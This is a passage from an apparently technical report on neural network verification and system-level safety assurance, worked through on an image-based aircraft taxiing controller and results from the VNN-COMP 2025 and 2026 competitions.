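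Some settings, such as the strength of glare on a wet surface, will still be uncertain. The tester can treat them as extra factors and see whether the conclusions change across their plausible range. Even then, the number of real runs limits how far the simulator's results can be trusted. If 30 real runs and their simulated counterparts all agree on pass or fail, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 10 per cent, and even a million simulated runs without a failure would not reduce that figure.

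## Proving properties of a neural network

Tests and designed experiments check only the inputs that testers try. Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. A program called a verifier analyses the network's weights and derives a limit on the output that holds for the whole set.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property to be proved is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Any input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample that refutes the property.

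For TaxiNet, X might contain every picture that differs from one particular photograph by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel, and Y might contain every estimate within 1 metre of the true offset. Local robustness queries like this are very common. A proof rules out all adversarial examples in X but does not cover pictures outside it.

Some queries cover wider sets of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Collins Aerospace that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the queries for this network check whether the prediction stays within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in stated ranges.

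A verifier can report that the property holds, return a counterexample, or stop without an answer. It is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Soundness matters more for assurance, because an unsound verifier can produce false evidence, while an incomplete one may only waste time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

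The methods are easiest to follow on networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper bound through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This takes little more computation than running the network, but the bound is too loose to prove the property because the method does not account for the two units sharing their inputs. The first unit can output 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, so they cannot both output 2 at once.

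Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs. If a ReLU's input ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which brings the bound down from 4 to 3. Lower bounds work the same way, using ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, a slope of 1 gives y ≥ −2, a slope of ½ gives y ≥ −1, and a slope of 0 gives the true minimum, 0. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights.

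An upper bound of 3 still doesn't prove that y stays below 2.5. To get the exact maximum, the verifier splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. Within each case, every ReLU follows a single straight line, so y is a linear formula.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative or zero | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
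| Negative or zero | Positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative or zero | Negative or zero | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the property holds.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with a bound that is quick to compute and splits into cases only where that bound is too loose. In the example, it starts with the linear bound of 3 and splits on the first unit. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, that unit outputs zero, and the linear bound on the other unit gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this branch needs no further splitting. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on the second unit and gets 2 in both halves. It examines three cases instead of four. In a large network, this method can avoid an enormous number of cases, because closing a branch early removes every case below it.

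A verifier can also split the inputs. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, both sums are positive throughout, and the linear method gives the exact maximum of 2 without splitting any unit. Splitting the inputs works well for networks with only a few inputs, but is infeasible for 150,528 pixel values. The example also shows why verifiers do best on small input sets, where few units can switch between on and off.

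### Exact encodings and reachable sets

Engineers can also hand the whole query to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, and output a, the encoding adds a variable d that is either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d is 1, these constraints force a to equal z, and if d is 0, they force a to be 0. The solver then maximizes y. If d can take fractional values, adding the last two constraints in the example gives a ≤ z/2 + 1, the same linear bound as before. Mixed-integer solvers therefore relax and split in much the same way as branch and bound. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, after tightening l and u with its own bounds.

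A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logical search with arithmetic to look for a counterexample, here an input with y above 2.5. It might first assume that the second unit is off, find that y can then be at most 2, and record that the second unit must be on in any counterexample. The same method shows that the first unit must also be on. With both units on, y is 2x₁, which is at most 2, so no counterexample exists. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, combines this way of learning from failed assumptions with bounds on the network.

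Reachability methods compute the set of values that each layer can produce. In the example, the possible pairs (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Interval propagation replaces the diamond with the square around it, whose corner at (2, 2) produces the false maximum of 4. The ReLUs map the diamond to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where y is at most 2. Star sets represent such shapes exactly, and the verifier splits them wherever a unit switches on or off. Zonotopes are symmetric shapes that require less computation. They are usually larger than the true set they enclose, and the standard enclosure in this example gives a maximum of 3.

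### Why the cost can double with each undecided unit

A ReLU is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units can produce about a billion cases and 300 units about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bounds usually let the verifier discard nearly all of these cases, but no known method does so for every network.

There is a theoretical reason for this. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that formal verification of neural networks is NP-complete. More exactly, finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is of the form "A or B or not C".

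A ReLU network can represent any such list, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause "A or B or not C" fails, and 0 if it is satisfied. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may still be easy to verify.

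### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The field's best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks for it, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network's five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice, such as turning left or not turning, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

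In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver adapted to ReLUs, together with ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

Verifier developers still use these properties as a benchmark. They check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers decided all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on each of the first 45 queries. Part of the improvement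 comes from faster computers, but much of it comes from better bounds and splitting. MathWorks' commercial software now includes a worked example of verifying these networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

In each of the 47 counterexamples, the scores break a written rule, but this doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. ACAS Xu was also unusually convenient to study because each input has a physical meaning. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as five ranges of numbers, which is impossible when the inputs are pictures of a taxiway.

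### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on the same queries, using rented computers of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The main ranking used 16 benchmarks, and nine more formed a separate track. The benchmarks included image classifiers, collision avoidance, malware detection, database indexing and aircraft maintenance. Network sizes ranged from about 100 parameters, for the smallest networks encoding 3-SAT puzzles, to 138 million for VGG16, an image classifier. A benchmark counted towards the main ranking only if at least half of the participants voted for it, which may have favoured problems that existing tools could handle.

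Each query had a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark added up to at most six hours. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and received zero if it gave no answer. The organisers rescaled the points so the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, for a possible total of 1,600. If two tools gave conflicting answers, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

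| Tool | Main method | Score | Correct answers | Wrong, exact rule | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
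| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The organisers counted errors in two ways. Under the exact rule, a counterexample was valid only if it broke the property when they ran it on their own computer. Under the tolerant rule, they also accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. This turned 382 of SobolBox's answers from apparently correct to errors, and in each case the answer was that the property held.

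SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs without examining the network's weights. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer describes as unsound. Such a tool can still score well, because under these scoring rules guessing raises the expected score if more than 93.75 per cent of guesses are right. Someone choosing a verifier for an assurance case should therefore check a tool's wrong answers before considering its score.

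### What the 2026 competition solved and left unsolved

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 queries in 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again. It proved 1,982 properties, found 1,182 counterexamples, gave one wrong answer and left 208 queries undecided. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 correct answers and none wrong. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

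The results of one entry, SuperSimple, show how much the more elaborate methods add. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent of the winner's total, but proved only 544 properties, 27 per cent of the winner's total. Violations are often easy to find, but most of the proofs required splitting or tighter bounds.

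The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
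| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The taxiing benchmark uses an image-based controller similar to the one in the running example. It joins the controller to a second network that generates runway pictures, so the combined network's only inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The queries check whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60 queries. These results don't settle whether proofs about generated pictures support a claim about a real aircraft.

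A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every query about VGG16, but left 39 per cent undecided for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the design behind most language models, multiply computed quantities together and use curved functions, which are harder to enclose between straight lines. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a basic linear method could verify, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

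Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but this result is suspect. The proposers had also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, while the winner proved 127, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The input sets are often tiny. In the moving-camera benchmark, the camera shifts by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. In the traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved any property, mostly because the networks violated the properties being checked. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries across three networks, even though two of those networks recognised German signs with over 95 per cent accuracy.

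Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained in this way classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the test images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2 brightness levels in 255 would alter the correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 queries were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

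### Rounding, bugs and altered networks

A mathematical proof usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors add a network's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another.

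Their tolerance of a millionth meant that one tool could correctly prove the exact property while another found an input that broke only the relaxed version. The 2026 rules therefore require the counterexample's input to meet the stated limits exactly. If the output breaks the property only when allowed an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

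In an assurance case, the simplest precaution against rounding error is to prove a stricter bound than the claim requires. If the claim is that TaxiNet's error stays below 1 metre, a proof for 0.99 metres leaves a centimetre for rounding. That should be ample, but engineers still have to bound the rounding error on the real computer. A verifier also has to control its own rounding, for instance by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers say that it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors.

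Bugs can cause more wrong answers than rounding. In 2026, Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 wrong answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, 86 of them on a single benchmark. The true number of false proofs could be higher, because the competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

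Some benchmarks are designed to expose such bugs. One turns 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks. Another, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of 2026 on SoundnessBench.

Running a second verifier may expose a false proof or settle a query that the first left open. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best tools complemented each other. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many queries that PeregriNN did not, and vice versa. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code. SuperSimple uses α,β-CROWN's library for its bounds, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

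Finally, the network in service may differ from the one in the proof. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, and other software may merge layers or resize the camera picture before it reaches the network. If rounding changed all four weights in the worked example from 1 to 1.01, the maximum would rise from 2 to 2.02. The deployed network could then exceed a proven limit of 2, although the 2.5 limit would still hold.

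Even the competition's networks are often simplified versions of practical ones. The database benchmark uses one large network in place of a tree of several smaller ones, because verifiers couldn't handle the switch between them. To support a claim about a product, engineers need to verify the exact file that the product runs, and repeat the proof after every retraining. The computing time for this costs less than driving the test miles again.

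### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. There is no comparable check on a report that a property holds unless the verifier also produces a proof certificate, which records the steps of the proof in a form that a separate program can check.

For the claim that y stays below 2.5 in the worked example, a certificate could contain three entries.

| Case | Formula for y | Inequalities to combine | Result |
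|---|---|---|---|
| Both units on | y = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | y = x₁ + x₂ | (x₁ ≤ 1) + (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| First off | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) + ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, that the formulas follow from the network, and that the multiplication and addition are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the cases or the multipliers, so the checker can be a much shorter program, use exact fractions, and get the same kind of scrutiny as conventional safety-critical software. An assessor would no longer have to trust a large verifier, whether people or an AI agent wrote it.

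Certificates can be very large, since a proof with a million branches needs a million entries. Even a correct certificate is useless if it was produced for the wrong version of the network, and exact arithmetic in the checker does not account for rounding on the aircraft's computer. Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published ways to produce certificates, but the competition did not require them in 2025 or 2026. Its organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal. For now, the competition checks counterexamples but leaves most proofs unchecked.

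### Large perception and language models

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, since researchers had mainly tested it on collections of small images. They noted that the computation needed for branch and bound grows exponentially with the depth of splitting, and that large networks such as VGG16 would need verifiers that use memory more efficiently. They judged that existing methods could not feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models.

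The VGG16 results of 2026 make part of this judgement out of date. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, and the benchmark includes queries in which all 150,528 pixel values can change. However, VGG16 is a design from 2014, and 18 queries about small changes to individual pictures are a narrow basis for confidence. Results for object detection are also encouraging, with 66 of 72 properties proved. But the benchmark's proposers had replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and used pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels.

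For language models, the evidence is much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The aim was to certify that no small change to the numbers representing the model's input would alter its choice of next token. For changes within one radius, 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples.

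These certificates are not proofs, because they rely on an estimated error multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers checked them by random sampling and attacks. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 per cent, but some certificates in the experiments were false. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false certificates in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This result is statistical evidence about the samples tried, and another input could still need a larger factor.

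Researchers are also trying to spread the work across several graphics processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Extra processors ease the memory shortage, but the number of cases doubles with each undecided unit, and adding processors can't match that growth. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reviewed 46 studies published from 2020 to mid-2025 and listed scaling to large and complex models among the main gaps, so the National Academies' judgement on language models still holds.

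A developer can instead verify a small filter that screens what reaches a large model. One competition benchmark uses networks with about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for example to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Each query covers a box around the numerical representations of several rewordings of one sentence. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 queries, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because the boxes also contain points between the rewordings. The proofs also do not cover the larger, unverified language model that turns each sentence into numbers.

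## Getting from a proof about the network to a claim about the system

A proof about a network helps an assurance case only if the proved property affects how the system behaves. Usually, nobody can write down the most useful properties of a network that processes images. To verify that a car's network detects every pedestrian, an engineer would need a formula that takes the pixel values and is true exactly when the picture contains a pedestrian, and that formula could replace the network.

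Even a short driving rule needs several kinds of specification. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a rule to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The car has to perceive the person, decide what to do and carry out the decision. A proof may be feasible at any one of these levels, but they warn that extending the result to the others is difficult.

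Engineers therefore tend to prove a property they can express, namely that small changes to the pixels barely change the output. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline and TaxiNet estimates 1 metre. A verifier might correctly prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel moves the estimate by more than 0.1 metres, even though the estimate is wrong by 4 metres.

Requiring the output to stay close to the surveyed offset avoids this, but the proof still covers only one photograph and its near-copies. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 10 levels produces a picture the proof doesn't cover, and so does rolling forward a few metres. The National Academies point out that real changes, such as weather, often don't correspond to any simple set of pixel changes.

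In an early proposal to cover larger regions, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) considered a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. They split this requirement into two parts. The car must stop within three seconds if the network reports red, and the network must report red if the light is red. To verify the second part, they suggested grouping training examples that share a label and proving that the network's output stays the same throughout each group's region. They had tried this on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. But ACAS Xu has only five inputs. With pictures of traffic lights, most real views would fall outside every region, so the proofs would not apply to them.

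### Following the aircraft round the loop

Closed-loop reachability analysis computes everywhere the aircraft could go. The engineer divides the possible offsets and headings into small cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angles the network could produce, and the aircraft's equations of motion give the range of possible next positions. The analysis marks every cell that this range touches and repeats the process from the marked cells. If no marked cell ever lies off the runway, the aircraft cannot leave the runway.

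This works for networks with a few inputs, but not for one that takes pixels as input. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore joined the network to a generator, a second network that generates runway pictures. The combined network has only four inputs, as in the verification competition's taxiing benchmark: offset, heading and two random numbers that stand for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

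They divided offset and heading into 128 ranges each, which makes 16,384 cells. The runway edges are 10 metres either side of the centreline. If the aircraft starts anywhere between them with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for cells where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably because it has no room to turn back.

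The marked region always contains the true one but is larger. Each cell is about 17 centimetres wide, and rounding outwards to whole cells can add almost a cell on each side at every step. If nothing counteracted this, 20 steps could add nearly 7 metres that the aircraft can't reach. A controller that halves the offset at every step also halves the excess from earlier steps, which keeps the total below 0.7 metres. Reachability analysis therefore works best on systems that correct their own errors quickly. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes analysing two control steps as one larger network, which avoids rounding between them. However, each added step brings two more random inputs and makes verification harder.

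The guarantee holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything further along, such as the crossing where Boeing's network lost the centreline. To check the generator, they measured how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one. The distances were mostly small, but a network can respond differently to two similar pictures, so the proof doesn't extend to a training picture just because it is close to a generated one. They suggest adding pixel noise to the generated pictures in later work. A proof that covered everything within a given distance of a generated picture would include every training picture within that distance.

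Engineers could add weather in the same way, using a generator with an input for rain. The National Academies recommend learned models for this purpose and say the resulting proof holds under specific assumptions about the environment. Someone must then show that the generator covers the rain conditions at the airport, which requires photographs of its runways when wet.

### A contract for the taxiing aircraft

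An assume-guarantee contract leaves the network out of the proof altogether. Engineers assume that the estimates are accurate to within some bound, and prove that the controller and aircraft are safe whenever the assumption holds. The controller that Katz and colleagues analysed sets the steering angle, in degrees, to

φ = −0.74 × (estimated offset in metres) − 0.44 × (estimated heading error in degrees).

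Suppose the offset estimate is always *b* metres too high and the heading estimate always *h* degrees too high. The aircraft stops turning when the two terms cancel. It then travels parallel to the centreline but *b* + 0.6*h* metres to one side of it, since 0.44 ÷ 0.74 is about 0.6.

Errors that change over time could be worse, because they might push the aircraft from side to side in rhythm with its own movement. At Katz and colleagues' taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, this controller damps such swings strongly. A standard calculation for small angles shows that varying errors add less than 1 per cent. If the errors never exceed *b* metres and *h* degrees, an aircraft that starts straight and on the centreline therefore satisfies

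largest offset ≤ 1.01 × (*b* + 0.6*h*).

Keeping the aircraft within 8 metres requires offset estimates accurate to about 4.9 metres if heading errors are at most 5 degrees, and to about 1.9 metres if they are at most 10 degrees. If heading errors can exceed about 13 degrees, the contract can't guarantee the 8-metre limit however accurate the offset estimates are. TaxiNet's average heading error was 7.86 degrees, but we can't tell from an average whether any of its errors reached 13. A formal proof would replace the small-angle approximation with reachability analysis, which is manageable because the model no longer contains any pixels.

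This contract is also stricter than it needs to be, because one bad picture violates it even if the aircraft hardly moves before the next good one. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) computed the weakest assumption about the estimates under which a model of the taxiing aircraft stays safe. They first confirmed that the model is safe with perfect estimates. They then allowed the estimates to take any value, found every way the aircraft could reach an offset beyond 8 metres or a heading error beyond 35 degrees, and worked backwards to identify the estimates that had to be ruled out.

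The coarsest version of the model has three ranges of offset and three of heading. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right and has turned more than 11.66 degrees to the right, three of the nine possible estimates are safe, including one that wrongly places the aircraft near the centre. All three are safe because they make the controller turn left. This gives developers a more useful requirement than "be accurate", because it specifies which mistakes are unsafe. With 101 ranges of offset, the computation took 82 seconds and reduced a model of 92,709 states to an assumption with 301 states.

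The model is crude, with only three steering commands and a fixed jump from one range to the next. A finer model would give a different assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They propose using the assumption as a criterion for testing and training, or checking it with a run-time monitor.

### What evidence can support the bound

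A contract turns the uncertainty about the network into an assumption, which still needs evidence. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, then proved, for example, that a car stays in its lane. But they could check only by experiment that the real perception system satisfied the contract. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) makes a similar criticism of an earlier method that replaced the perception system with a simple approximation. The method measured how often the approximation held on data but gave no formal bound on how often it would hold in future.

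Conformal prediction can provide such a bound. An engineer measures the errors on 999 pictures, sorts them and takes the tenth largest. If a new picture comes from the same source, its error exceeds that value with a probability of at most 1 per cent, whatever the distribution of errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) combines these bounds with reachability analysis. Because errors vary with the system's position and motion, the method sets separate bounds for different states. For the taxiing aircraft, the large errors near the runway edge would then not raise the bound for pictures taken on the centreline.

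A bound of 1 per cent per picture is far too weak for a whole taxi run. At one picture a second, a ten-minute run uses 600 pictures, so at that rate about six of them would violate the property. To claim that at most one run in 1,000 contains a violation, an engineer would need to show a violation rate of no more than about one in 600,000 pictures. By the rule of three, that takes 1.8 million independent pictures without a violation.

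Direct testing would require 2,995 complete runs for the same claim, and those runs would contain the same number of pictures. By this calculation, the contract doesn't reduce the amount of testing. However, it lets engineers collect the pictures by towing the aircraft with the controller switched off, and reuse them if they later change the controller. They can also test less if the proof tolerates occasional bad estimates, as it does under the weakest assumption.

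### Turning test results into a system failure rate

A contract gives no failure rate if the network sometimes violates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed this in the closed-loop case study that supplied TaxiNet's average errors. In their model of the system, they replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities, based on how often the network gave each estimate on the 11,108 test pictures. For example, the probability that the network mistakes an aircraft turned to one side for a straight one is 37.7 per cent. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the table, applies the controller's response and moves the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the exact probability that the aircraft in this model reaches an offset of more than 8 metres.

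The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, whatever the size of the network. It assumes that the test pictures are representative and that the kinds of picture the network receives stay the same over time. The model also draws each estimate separately, so it ignores mistakes that persist. In the model, the chance of wrongly choosing "straight" three times in a row is 5.4 per cent, but if glare caused the first mistake and lasted for three pictures, the chance could be close to 37.7 per cent.

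The table is an estimate from a limited sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 pictures with the aircraft turned the other way led the network to choose the opposite side, but the true rate could still be 0.14 per cent. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes a model that uses probability ranges throughout instead of single values.

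A single table can also hide large differences between conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides TaxiNet's pictures into bright and dark ones. The network chose the correct heading class in 91.25 per cent of bright pictures and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. The paper then models 40 steps of taxiing, with at least a 90 per cent probability that the aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight along it.

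| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step, from the pooled pictures | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the figure for darkness. Watson and colleagues also bounded the probability of an error over *k* scenarios in any order. It is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k if each scenario has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a state that meets the starting condition for the next. This lets engineers analyse each scenario once and combine the results, but the bound weakens quickly. With ε at 1 per cent, it reaches 63 per cent after 100 scenarios.

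### Combining proofs with tests in ScenicProver

*Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) listed contracts that allow for imperfect components among the tools engineers still lacked. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that can handle such contracts. Engineers describe each component and its contract, then support the contract with a proof, simulated tests or a stated assumption. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the formal parts. The software combines the probabilities and produces an assurance case that records the evidence for each claim.

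The first case study is a car with automatic emergency braking, which must keep its distance from the car in front. It has three distance sensors and uses the median of their readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no guarantee. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median must be accurate too, because it lies between their readings or equals one of them, whatever the camera's reading. That proof covers 35 per cent of the simulated conditions, so all the testing can be done in the other 65 per cent.

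After eight hours of testing, Vin and colleagues could claim that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases, at 99.8 per cent confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the same amount of testing supported a lower bound of only 91.55 per cent. Fifteen minutes of testing with the guarantees gave a stronger result than eight hours without them.

In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. The proofs and assumptions covered 53 per cent of the conditions. After eight hours, the lower bound on success was 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent for testing the whole system. The upper bound on failure fell by about half, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, roughly as expected when only the other 47 per cent of conditions need simulation.

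These figures fall far short of aviation targets. The braking result allows a failure in one case in 18, and the drone result one in about 500. More testing would not take the braking result above 99 per cent, because the assumed reliability of the brakes themselves is only 99 per cent and the method adds the failure probabilities.

Neither case study tests a real perception network. The simulation models the car's camera by adding a small random error to the true distance, and it models the other sensors in a similar way. The results therefore show that combining proofs with tests makes better use of a testing budget, but they don't show that a bound on a real network's errors would hold. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to later work. The method also has a practical benefit for systems with networks that developers often retrain, because retraining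 the camera network would require new tests but wouldn't invalidate the proof about the median.

### Guaranteed safe AI

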